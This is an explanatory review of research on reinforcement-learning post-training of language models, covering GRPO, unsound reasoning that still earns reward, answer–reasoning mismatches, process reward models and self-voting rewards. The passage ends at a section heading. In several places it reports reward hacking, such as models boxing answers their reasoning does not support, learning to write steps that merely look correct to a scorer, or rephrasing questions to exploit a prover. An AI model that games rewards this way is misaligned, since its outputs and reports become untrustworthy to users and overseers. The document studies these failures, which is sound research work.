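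*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, July 2026) is a controlled study of how models combine known moves. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on a made-up language of string-rewriting rules. One rule might allow "ae" to become "c", and another "bc" to become "a". The task was to shrink a long string to a single symbol. A program could check every step because the researchers had written the rules, but the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

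The model had to finish within 256 tokens, which was too few for the ordinary one-rule-at-a-time solution on the harder problems. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts by merging steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". These merged steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered the ordinary ones by about iteration 12,500. Most of them were valid, even though the reward did not require valid steps.

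Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its successful samples. The model improved faster at first, then stalled. It produced many new shortcuts, but many were invalid, because the model also learned to imitate bad steps in samples that succeeded despite them. GRPO also uses failed samples, so a step becomes less likely if it appears more often in failed samples than in successful ones. They report the same central result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying Boolean circuits, where the model trained with GRPO found solutions within 16 samples that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

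This is consistent with the mathematics of the mean reward, in which a rare path falls behind when a common one also earns the reward. Here the token limit kept the common path from earning the reward on the hard problems, so the merged steps had no successful alternative to compete with. The result is somewhat specific to that limit, though, because with more tokens the starting model might have solved the problems by its old method.

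Two other studies that report gains also changed the training conditions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compared ordinary RLVR with a version that chooses questions according to the model's current limits. It reports that the model trained with this version solved more problems than the base model within 256 samples. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) found that ordinary training made models more reliable at carrying out a plan but left them stuck at a "coverage wall" on really new problems. In a synthetic version of the task, models got past this wall when given the right training data.

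*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, examines whether sampling the base model differently could produce the trained model's results. For the pairs of models tested, changing the sampling method and the number of samples could often reproduce the trained model's curve. According to the paper, though, a sampling rule that works on one benchmark may not work on another.

Sampling can't settle part of the argument over "new" abilities, because no number of failures proves that a probability is zero. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at each of 32 problems, its average pass rate is probably below one in 10,000. The rate may still be above zero, since a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. For someone making only 16 attempts, a pass rate of one in 10,000 is practically the same as zero.

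The training mixture in the rewriting study didn't include the two hardest levels, so the model was never rewarded directly for solving them. It learned its merged steps on easier problems, some of which the starting model could already solve occasionally, and applied them to the harder ones. The same kind of spillover between questions made Qwen2.5-7B lose 43 test questions, but here it helped the model.

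## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

A reward for the final answer gives a lucky guess the same credit as a careful derivation, so it isn't obvious why the merged steps in the string-rewriting study were mostly valid.

Wen and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model. An AIME question asks about the diagonals of every rhombus whose corners lie on a certain hyperbola. The response assumes that the rhombus is a square, which would give 960. It then misplaces a corner, which halves the result to 480, and 480 happens to be the right answer.

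### Why sound reasoning earns more on average

Wen and colleagues call reasoning correct if its logic is accurate and leads to the right answer. To keep this apart from a correct answer, call such reasoning sound. For one question, let $p_c$ be the probability that a sample's reasoning is sound. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sample with sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for a sample with unsound reasoning. Their theorem has four premises:

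1. The reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. Sound reasoning gives the right answer more often, so $\alpha > \beta$. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge and logic that a model picks up before this stage of training.
3. The group contains both right and wrong answers.
4. The group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their true values.

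The pass rate is then $p = p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$, and the average GRPO advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning does so 20% of the time, and only one sample in ten is sound. Out of 100 samples, 10 are sound and 9 of those are right, while 90 are unsound and 18 of those are right. The pass rate is 27%, so a right answer has an advantage of +1.64 and a wrong one −0.61. Sound samples average 0.9 × 1.64 − 0.1 × 0.61 = +1.42, and unsound ones average −0.16. Two thirds of the rewarded samples used unsound reasoning, but training also lowers the probability of the 72 unsound samples that gave wrong answers.

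The fourth premise is stronger than necessary for the result. A sample's reasoning affects its advantage only through its reward, so the average advantages have these signs for any group of two or more samples. But small groups make individual updates erratic. With eight samples, 36% of groups in this example contain some lucky answers, some wrong answers and no sound reasoning, so they reinforce only unsound reasoning.

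The proof assumes nothing about logic except the second premise, so "sound" could be replaced by any property that makes a right answer more likely. An earlier version of the paper by Wen and colleagues replaces it with length. If long reasoning is right more often than short reasoning, the same algebra implies that responses will get longer. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why responses grew longer in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RLVR straight from a base model.

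### When luck wins

Guessable answers raise $\beta$. On a yes-or-no question, blind guessing is right half the time, which narrows the gap between sound and faulty reasoning without closing it. The effect is worse on problems with many steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) discusses parity, the task of deciding whether a count is odd or even. Every wrong combination of steps passes the checker half the time, so a chain with one bad step earns no more on average than a chain with ten. With ten steps and two options for each, only one of the 1,024 possible chains would earn more than the rest, and a group of eight samples would rarely include it. The paper also gives a case where each additional wrong step makes a pass much less likely, and training time then grows only with the square of the number of steps.

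A reliable shortcut is more dangerous than guessing. In the example above, $\beta = 0.2$ is an average over many unsound paths. Suppose one is a shortcut that appears in 10% of samples and is always right on this question, while the rest are right one time in ten. Then $\alpha$ is still 0.9 and $\beta$ is still 0.2, so the second premise, $\alpha > \beta$, holds at first. Under the replicator equation used earlier, sound reasoning grows from 10% of samples to 36%, when the pass rate reaches 90%. Sound reasoning then declines toward zero as the shortcut takes over. During this decline, unsound reasoning succeeds more often than sound reasoning, so the premise is false. Wen and colleagues conclude that $p_c$ rises monotonically, but this requires the premise to hold at every step of training.

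They accept that a base model's biases can lead to bad reasoning being rewarded. They suspect this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

Sound reasoning can become less likely even while the premise holds. In the earlier softmax example with three responses, suppose the common path, at 40%, is unsound but always right, while the rare path, at 1%, is sound. Then $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ stays below 1 throughout. The sound path always has a positive advantage, but its probability still shrinks, as in the earlier example. A positive advantage guarantees growth under the replicator equation, but not under ordinary gradient ascent on the logits.

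On a single question, averaging over samples penalises faulty reasoning that only sometimes reaches the right answer, but it can't penalise an error that always reaches it. Averaging over questions can penalise that error too, provided that the training set contains questions on which it fails. For example, treating every rhombus as a square will give wrong answers to most other rhombus questions, so a model that does this everywhere loses reward. Bu and colleagues object to this pull toward widely valid methods, but here it favours correctness.

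### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

To measure the effect in real models, Wen and colleagues use CoT-Pass@K. If $D$ of $G$ samples have both a right answer and correct reasoning, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}.$$

This is the chance that $K$ samples picked from the $G$ include at least one success. There were too many solutions to mark by hand, so a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, marked them. It received the question and the solution, listed any calculation, logical or conceptual errors and any missing steps, and then gave a yes or no verdict. It judged each sample three times, and Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require at least one yes, a majority, or all three.

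They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in other studies, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and the AMC problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. A second pair of models, whose starting model had already learned to imitate a stronger reasoner, showed no clear gap on AIME at large $K$, even on CoT-Pass@K. The case for new sound reasoning in mathematics therefore rests mainly on one pair of models and two short exams.

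Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training themselves and judged samples during it. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 400 steps, the median share was only about 0.7 on questions that the model answered correctly almost every time. GRPO can't remove the remaining faults, because groups with only correct answers produce no update.

Wen and colleagues call the judge a key limitation of their study and report that it sometimes gave contradictory verdicts on the same solution. They inspected cases where the base model had a few right answers but no approved reasoning, and they agreed with the rejections. This guards against a judge that is too harsh on the base model, but not against one that is too lenient on the trained model. They mention that their results could also mean that training taught the model to write reasoning in which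 this particular judge finds no errors. The judge also counts missing steps as errors, which puts a terse base model at a disadvantage.

Asking the judge three times helps only if its mistakes are independent. Suppose a question has 20 lucky samples, with correct answers but faulty reasoning. The judge wrongly approves one in ten, and a sample passes only if all three verdicts are yes. The chance that at least one lucky sample passes is 2% if the mistakes are independent, and 88% if the judge repeats the same mistakes each time. Random leniency would mostly help the base model at large $K$, so it can't explain the gap on AIME, but leniency toward the trained model's style could.

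In a test that did not use the judge, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on reasoning from different stages of the RLVR run and measured their accuracy on AIME. Copies trained on reasoning from later stages scored higher, and those trained on the final model's reasoning nearly matched its accuracy. This also held for reasoning that the judge had marked as faulty, so the judge's yes-or-no verdicts evidently miss part of the improvement.

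### Are the rare paths worth keeping?

Wen and colleagues' judge assesses a path's logic, not its probability, so Bu and colleagues' objection that they class rare paths as wrong and assume common ones are right is not quite accurate. But many of the base model's rare successes on AIME failed the judge, so Wen and colleagues see little loss when such paths disappear, while Bu and colleagues consider them valuable.

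The two theorems are compatible, and both could hold in a single training run. In Bu and colleagues' model, a path earns reward only if it is a correct way to solve that instance, so there are no lucky guesses. Wen and colleagues' $p_c$ is the total probability of all sound reasoning, so it can rise while the rarest sound paths vanish.

To decide between the two sides, one could collect the base model's right answers, rank them by their original probability, verify every step, and count how many of the rare ones that disappear during training are sound. If most are unsound, little is lost. If many are sound, and some questions have no other sound route, Bu and colleagues are right to worry. A study of Lean proofs by He and colleagues did much of this. Every rewarded path in Lean is sound, and training still neglected the rarest. That supports Bu and colleagues on how training behaves, but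 it can't show how many rare successes in ordinary mathematics are sound. On AIME, the judged results suggest that pass@k overstates the loss. Both sides want checkers that can verify intermediate steps.

### Answers that part from their reasoning

A response's reasoning can also fail to support its answer. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, describe a response that derives $X = -11$ and then boxes the expected answer, 10.

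Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. A judge model extracted the conclusion of the reasoning in each response and compared it with the boxed answer. Accuracy with supporting reasoning counts only right answers that match that conclusion.

| Training | Accuracy | Right but unsupported | Accuracy with supporting reasoning |
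|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| RLVR | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| RLVR with a process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| RLVR with pointwise reasoning scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| RLVR with groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

RLVR raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but correct answers without supporting reasoning rose by 4.5 points, so accuracy with supporting reasoning ended about where it started. It peaked at about 51% between steps 20 and 30, then fell until training ended at step 140.

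Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, found that when similar models' reasoning and answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. The models were evidently getting some answers without relying on that reasoning, which is a clue to the cause. In the terms of the theorem, if the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, then $\alpha = \beta$, both average advantages are zero, and the reward doesn't favour sound reasoning.

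The judge in Jia and colleagues' study made two recurring mistakes. It had no access to the images, so it sometimes flagged a letter answer whose meaning appeared only in the picture, and it sometimes mistook an early guess for the final conclusion. The first mistake can't explain the whole rise in mismatches, because they also rose from 1.8% to 14.7% on questions without answer options.

The mismatch rate also depends on the training data. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K's text-only word problems, accuracy rose by about three points and mismatches fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. In that comparison, the run on image questions ended with 8.2% mismatches, compared with 19% in the main experiment. Answer-only rewards allow this failure, but its frequency varies widely.

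### Ranking the correct samples

The most successful fix in the table leaves the answer key in charge and uses a judge only to separate right answers from one another. For each question:

1. The checker marks all the samples, and the wrong ones get 0.
2. A language model reads all the right ones together and ranks their reasoning, with ties allowed.
3. Each right sample scores the share of the other right samples that it beats, with a tie counting as half.
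4. The program subtracts the average of these scores and adds the result to the checker's reward of 1.

Suppose four of eight samples are right, and the judge ranks those four with A first, B and C tied, and D last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which become +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 after subtracting the average. Adding these to the reward of 1 for a correct answer gives final rewards of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. GRPO then gives A an advantage of +1.79, B and C +0.89, D zero, and each wrong sample −0.89. Without the ranking, all four right samples would have had +1. No right sample can get a reward below 0.5, so even a bad judge can't give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one.

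The ranking also gives GRPO a training signal when all eight answers are right, which is where the DAPO run stalled. The judge can still misread the reasoning, but plain accuracy, which is measured only against the answer key, rose from 53.6% under RLVR to 55.9%.

Pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades each sample separately, gave most of the benefit. Jia and colleagues argue that ranking is steadier because its rewards varied less when judging was repeated, with a variance of 0.016 against 0.026 for pointwise scoring. Part of that difference arises because ranking always gives wrong samples a reward of exactly zero. Other ways of turning ranks into rewards gave between 53.2% and 54.7%, so the exact formula matters little.

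### Rewarding a match

CORA directly rewards reasoning that supports the answer. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 label model responses according to whether the reasoning supported the answer, and trained a small text classifier on about 70,000 of the labeled responses. During RLVR, the classifier takes the question, reasoning and answer as input and returns the probability that the reasoning supports the answer. Its output matched GPT-5's labels 87% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time in mathematics.

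Adding this probability directly to the correctness reward causes a problem late in training. Once all the samples for a question are correct, their rewards differ only in match score, and GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the standard deviation. CORA therefore normalises the two rewards separately and adds the resulting advantages with fixed weights, such as 1 for correctness and 0.5 for the match. In a test on one model, adding the rewards before normalising gave lower accuracy than CORA's method on all five benchmarks.

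Across four models and five benchmarks, CORA lowered the mismatch rate in 17 of 20 cases and raised accuracy in 15, with the least regular results on the smaller models. A breakdown for the strongest model on MathVision, a set of mathematics questions with images, shows what a match is worth:

| Response | RLVR | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Match, right answer | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| Match, wrong answer | 30.2% | 53.8% |
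| Mismatch, right answer | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Mismatch, wrong answer | 59.2% | 29.8% |

Right answers with matching reasoning became more common, but wrong answers with matching reasoning increased by far more. Among matching responses, 23% were right under RLVR and 22% under CORA. The reward made the written reasoning a better guide to the answer without making that reasoning more reliable. (The main results put RLVR's mismatch rate on this benchmark at only 15.8%, so the two counts must treat some responses differently, perhaps unfinished ones.)

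### Reasoning that another model can finish

*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) rewards responses without using a judge. Its method cuts each response off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and a smaller model whose weights stay fixed continues from there. If the continuation reaches the right answer, the original response earns a transfer reward of 1. This reward has ten times the weight of the reward for the original answer.

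This would catch the response that derives −11 but gives 10 as its boxed answer, since another model would probably continue the reasoning to −11. It also gives no reward for agreement on a wrong answer, which was a problem in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 mathematics problems and compared the result with ordinary RLVR.

| Test | Measure | Before | RLVR | With transfer reward |
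|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | One sample | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| MATH-500 | Vote of 64 | 82.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| AMC 2023 | One sample | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AMC 2023 | Vote of 64 | 60.8% | 61.7% | 67.5% |

On both tests, the transfer reward improved voting accuracy more than single-sample accuracy, so the correct answer won the vote more often. It also matched RLVR's accuracy on MATH-500 with about 40% as many training steps, although each step also requires running the second model.

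These scores measure answers rather than the soundness of the reasoning, and the transfer reward can also miss unsound reasoning. If both errors in the rhombus solution came before the cut, the second model could continue from them and still reach 480.

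## Scoring partial solutions by averaging over continuations

The transfer reward comes from completing a partial solution once and checking the result. Averaging the results of many completions gives the continuation value, which developers use to choose among a model's samples and to reward individual steps in training. Bu and colleagues originally criticized scores of this kind.

### Choosing without an answer key

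A user's question doesn't come with a known answer, as training questions do, so a checker can't pick out the correct sample. Instead, an outcome reward model scores the samples, after training on a model's past samples that the checker labeled as correct or incorrect. Best-of-N selection draws $N$ samples from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. If the scores always agreed with the checker, best-of-N would succeed whenever at least one sample was correct, so its accuracy would equal pass@N.

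A process reward model, which scores each step, can also guide a language model as it writes a solution. In beam search, the language model generates several possible next steps, a program keeps the few with the highest scores, and the language model continues from those.

People can label steps by hand, as annotators did for a dataset called PRM800K, but this is expensive. The usual substitute is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model samples $K$ continuations from step $s_t$ and a program compares each final answer $a_k$ with the correct answer $a^*$. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two common labels:

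$$\hat y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k=a^*], \qquad \hat y_{\text{hard}} = \max_k \mathbf{1}[a_k=a^*].$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that end correctly. The hard label is 1 if any of them does.

### A sound step that scores 0.2

Suppose a model is asked how many ways there are to make a dollar from coins. One sample starts by listing cases by the number of quarters. Another sets up a generating function, a product of polynomials in which one coefficient counts the combinations. Both steps are correct. From the list of cases, 7 of 10 continuations reach the right answer, so its soft label is 0.7. The generating function's label is only 0.2 because the model usually makes a mistake when multiplying the polynomials. A third sample that miscounts a case might score 0.5 if the model often corrects the mistake later.

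The score is a useful measure of this model's chance of finishing correctly, and a search should prefer the step at 0.7 if the same model will continue from it. However, the score is a poor label for whether a step is sound. Hard labels help a little, since both sound steps get a 1, but they fail when the model succeeds less often. With eight continuations, a sound step from which the model succeeds 5% of the time is labeled "wrong" 66% of the time.

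Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the damage by comparing three scorers. They trained one on Monte Carlo labels and another on a language model's verdicts, using the same 860,000 samples for both, and a third on the smaller human-labelled PRM800K. They tested each scorer on finding the first wrong step in a solution or accepting the solution as correct.

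| Source of step labels | Correct GSM8K solutions accepted | Correct OlympiadBench solutions accepted | OlympiadBench errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 91.2% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Language model | 99.0% | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| Human annotators | 95.3% | 87.3% | 35.7% |

The Monte Carlo scorer did well on GSM8K's school problems, where the model usually completes a solution correctly. On competition problems it rejected most correct solutions, as one would expect if sound steps there seldom lead to a correct answer. Not every scorer trained on Monte Carlo labels rejects so many correct solutions. One trained on Math-Shepherd, another Monte Carlo dataset, accepted 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors.

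The order reversed in best-of-8 selection. The Monte Carlo scorer averaged 65.9% over seven benchmarks, the language-model scorer 65.3% and the human-labelled scorer 64.9%, all slightly below majority voting at 66.2%. Selection counts only final answers, so a scorer isn't penalized for passing flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the samples on which the Monte Carlo labels and the language model agreed about where the first error was. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on data filtered this way reached 67.6%.

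Undervaluing correct steps can also make a search fail. *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about two triathletes, in which the slower one takes 170 + 10 = 180 minutes. A process reward model scored two correct versions of this step at 0.657 and 0.648, but scored two versions that wrongly subtracted the 10 at 0.710 and 0.661. A search that keeps the two highest-scoring steps would drop both correct ones.

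### Why more samples can hurt

In Bu and colleagues' theory, the outcome score is the population reward, and the process score averages over both instances and continuations. Proposition 4.2 compares an easy valid path with a hard valid path that shares its first steps and then diverges. The easy path has the higher outcome score, and its first step after the split has the higher process score.

The first half of the proposition is close to an assumption, because the tree model is defined so that more likely paths are correct more often. The second half follows from the advantage gap between likely and unlikely steps.

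Theorem 4.1 applies this to an instance that only hard paths solve, where those paths branch off from an easy valid one. Selection then fails with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ once $N$ is large enough. Up to constants, the thresholds are

$$N \ge \frac{\log \epsilon}{\log(1-M^{1-L})} \;\text{(outcome scores)}, \qquad N \ge \frac{\log \epsilon}{\log(1-1/M)} \;\text{(process scores)}.$$

With ten likely steps per state, ten layers and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is about three billion complete samples, compared with 29 candidates at each step, so step-by-step selection reaches the failure far sooner.

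If the pool contains an easy valid path, that path outscores every hard one, including the one that is right for this instance. Drawing more samples only makes it more likely that the pool contains an easy path. In the small graph, where the easy path has a probability of 41.3%, a pool of 15 samples lacks it about once in 3,000 tries. The same pool contains a given hard path with a probability of 7.5% about 69% of the time, so the right solution is usually in the pool but is not selected. Average accuracy still goes up, as it does when training suppresses the hard paths.

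### What the simulation selected

Bu and colleagues also ran selection on the small graph, with $N=15$ and scores for Task 1. The table gives percentages of the selected paths.

| Selection | Task 1 easy | Task 1 hard | Task 1 invalid | Task 2 easy | Task 2 hard | Task 2 invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.67 | 8.07 | 70.27 | 20.03 | 1.10 | 78.87 |
| Outcome scores | 21.00 | 7.30 | 71.70 | 20.23 | 0.97 | 78.80 |
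| Process scores | 99.13 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 13.42 | 36.77 | 49.82 |
| Soft best-of-N | 8.98 | 19.30 | 71.72 | 7.00 | 17.27 | 75.73 |

On Task 1, process scores nearly eliminated the hard paths, as the theorem predicts, and raised single-answer accuracy from about 17% to about 72%. Their pass@30 of 0.65 was the lowest of any method, but the base model solved only 12 more of the 200 test instances, a difference that could be chance.

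The outcome row is hard to believe. If 21.67% of samples are easy and the easy path has the highest score, a pool of 15 contains an easy one about 97% of the time, and selection should return it. Instead, the row is almost identical to the base model's, as if no selection had taken place. Bu and colleagues still list outcome scores among the methods that over-favour easy paths, but only their proof supports this.

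On Task 2, process scores raised the share of hard paths from 1.10% to 36.77%, probably because the program broke a tie at random and not because the predicted bias was reversed. Of the eight paths that start from Task 2's question, one is easy and valid, three are hard and valid, and four are invalid. Choosing among them at random would give 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%, very close to the reported figures. Bu and colleagues enumerated the paths instead of sampling them, so the tie probably arose because the Task 1 scores were zero for all eight.

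### When the scorer reads the question

The theorem's conclusion reverses if the scorer reads the question and judges each instance perfectly. The hard path then scores highest whenever it appears in the pool, so more samples help. The theorem also doesn't apply to Monte Carlo scores for a fixed instance.

Xu and colleagues found that trained scorers' scores hardly change without the question, which seems to favour Bu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also had the reward models choose among samples, and those results are better evidence of how much the scorers use the question. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks for two of their pairings of model and scorer.

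| What the scorer received | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Solution with another question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Without the question, selection kept 1.7 of its 2.1 points of gain for Qwen and 7.4 of its 10.4 for Llama. With the wrong question, Llama's whole gain disappeared, which would not happen if the scorer ignored questions. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores most of all on GSM8K, so these scorers evidently compare the solution with the question when they have both. Leaving the question out probably reduces the gain so little because a worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers.

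So the theorem describes an extreme case. A scorer trained to minimise its squared error predicts the average correctness of all the cases it can't tell apart. In the decimals example, it can mark down a left-to-right comparison only if it detects the plus signs. The bias toward common methods grows as the scorer misses more of what makes the instance different.

### Rewarding progress under another model

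Even for a single problem instance, a continuation score reflects both how good a step is and how good the position before it was. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Rewarding Progress* with a beam of two partial solutions, from which the model succeeds 60% and 30% of the time. Steps from the first lead to success rates of 70%, 55% and 50%, and the best step from the second leads to 50%. A search that keeps the two highest scores takes the steps at 70% and 55%, even though the 55% step lowered the chance of success by 5 points and the best step from the second solution, which it drops, raised it by 20.

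Their remedy is to reward the change, as measured by a separate model $\mu$ called the prover:

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s).$$

Here $V^\mu$ and $Q^\mu$ are the prover's success rates before and after the step. The full reward for a step is $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$, where $Q^\pi$ is the trained model's own success rate after the step and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

The prover has to be a different model from the one being trained. If the trained model were its own prover, the reward would be $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi - \alpha V^\pi$. The second term is the same for every possible next step, so it drops out of the average gradient like any baseline, leaving the ordinary outcome gradient multiplied by $1+\alpha$. A process reward built this way from the model's own continuations may reduce noise, but on average it favours the same outputs as the mean reward.

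The prover also has to be moderately strong, because its success rate can't separate good steps from bad ones if it is so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds. One way to build a prover is to take the best of $K$ attempts by the original model, which raises a success rate of $Q$ to $1-(1-Q)^K$. For the two coin steps, with success rates of 0.7 and 0.2, the best of four gives 0.99 and 0.59, while the best of 32 gives more than 0.999 for both. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's success rates as the reward, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve it from there.

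With well-chosen provers, beam search on Google's Gemma models was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, adding the progress reward gave over 7% higher accuracy than the outcome reward alone and needed about a sixth as many samples. It also preserved coverage. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from, while the one trained with progress rewards still did better than that starting model. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because the progress reward credits a step that makes progress even if the sample fails. A rare step gets this credit only if it improves the prover's chances of solving the problem.

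### Sampling by score

Another remedy keeps the scorer and changes the selection. In soft best-of-N, which Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, introduced, a program draws $n$ samples and returns sample $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}},$$

where $r_i$ is its score. As $\lambda$ approaches 0 this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as $\lambda$ grows it becomes a random pick, which reproduces the base model. Take a pool of one easy path with a score of 0.73 and one hard path with 0.13. Ordinary selection never returns the hard path. With $\lambda = 0.5$, soft selection returns it 23% of the time.

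As $n$ grows, the results approach a distribution proportional to $P(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where $P$ is the base model. Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Training with a KL penalty targets a distribution of the same form. Bu and colleagues show that a mild enough setting keeps every hard path above a chosen minimum probability.

This limits the harm from a bad score but doesn't correct the score. The ratio of hard to easy paths is still lower than in the base model, because the easy path has the higher score. The soft row in the simulation table is therefore also puzzling, since it shows the easy share on Task 1 falling from 21.67% to 8.98%, and weighting by score can't reduce the share of the highest-scoring path. Under the formula and settings that Bu and colleagues give, the easy share should have risen to about 28% and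 the hard share should have fallen to just under 8%. The row is therefore not evidence that soft selection brings rare paths back.

Bu and colleagues also derive a step-by-step version, whose process reward is $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R} \mid s]$ (their $\lambda$ multiplies the score instead of dividing it). They argue that this quantity ranks steps in the same order as the plain average. That holds for rewards of 0 and 1, but can fail for the fractional scores in their definition. Suppose one step always leads to a score of 0.5, and another leads to 0.9 or 0 with equal chance. The plain average ranks the first step higher, 0.5 to 0.45. With $\lambda = 5$, the exponential version ranks the second higher, 0.76 to 0.5. The exponential version can therefore rank an uncertain step with a high possible score above a step that has a better average.

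### Process rewards next to an answer key

In RLVR, process scores can help show which steps led to the result, and they can provide a training signal even when every sample in a group is wrong. But the model may learn to write steps that score well whether or not they are correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, adding a process reward model removed nearly all of RLVR's gain in accuracy.

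Some newer methods restrict the scorer's influence. *VeriGate* (2026) is motivated by the concern that process reward models can be biased and exploited, whereas a good checker is reliable. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), its method uses process scores only where the outcome rewards give no signal within the group. The scorer then can't override the checker in a group with both right and wrong answers. But when every answer in the group is wrong, nothing corrects the scorer's biases, and a scorer trained on continuations may give higher scores to the familiar steps that keep failing on that question.

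Other methods don't use continuations. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, ask an existing model one yes-or-no question about each step. The model answers with probabilities, which they standardise and add to the advantage. In tests that included household tasks and web shopping, the scores identified useful steps in failed attempts, and the trained agents wasted fewer actions and looped less often. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. They alternate between updating the process reward model and the policy, and report better results than earlier methods in mathematics and coding.

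A scorer can also learn to check individual steps when it is trained only on outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to reason about a solution, label each step, and then judge the final answer. The reward depends only on the final judgement, yet the model also gets better at checking steps. This may be because, by Wen and colleagues' theorem, a reward for right verdicts favours careful checking if careful checking leads to the right verdict more often than careless checking does. Unlike a Monte Carlo label, the label this model gives a step doesn't depend on whether the model could have finished the solution.

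## Rewards taken from the model's own votes

The scorers in the previous section mostly learned from answers that a checker had marked. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses no correct answers at any stage. It takes a model's most common answer to each question as the label and rewards the samples that agree with it. The average reward that training raises is therefore the share of samples that give the most common answer.

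### From votes to labels

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *TTRL*. One visit to a question goes as follows:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answers and counts them.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the label.
4. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the responses, using these rewards in place of a checker's.

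The next time a question comes up in training, the updated model votes again, so the label can change. The method is called "test-time" because Zuo and colleagues trained on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then measured accuracy on the same questions.

If $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a response to question $x$ ends in answer $a$, the expected reward with a very large vote is

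$$\max_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

This reaches 1 whenever all the responses give the same answer. A model that answered 0 to every question would get full reward.

### One question gained, one lost

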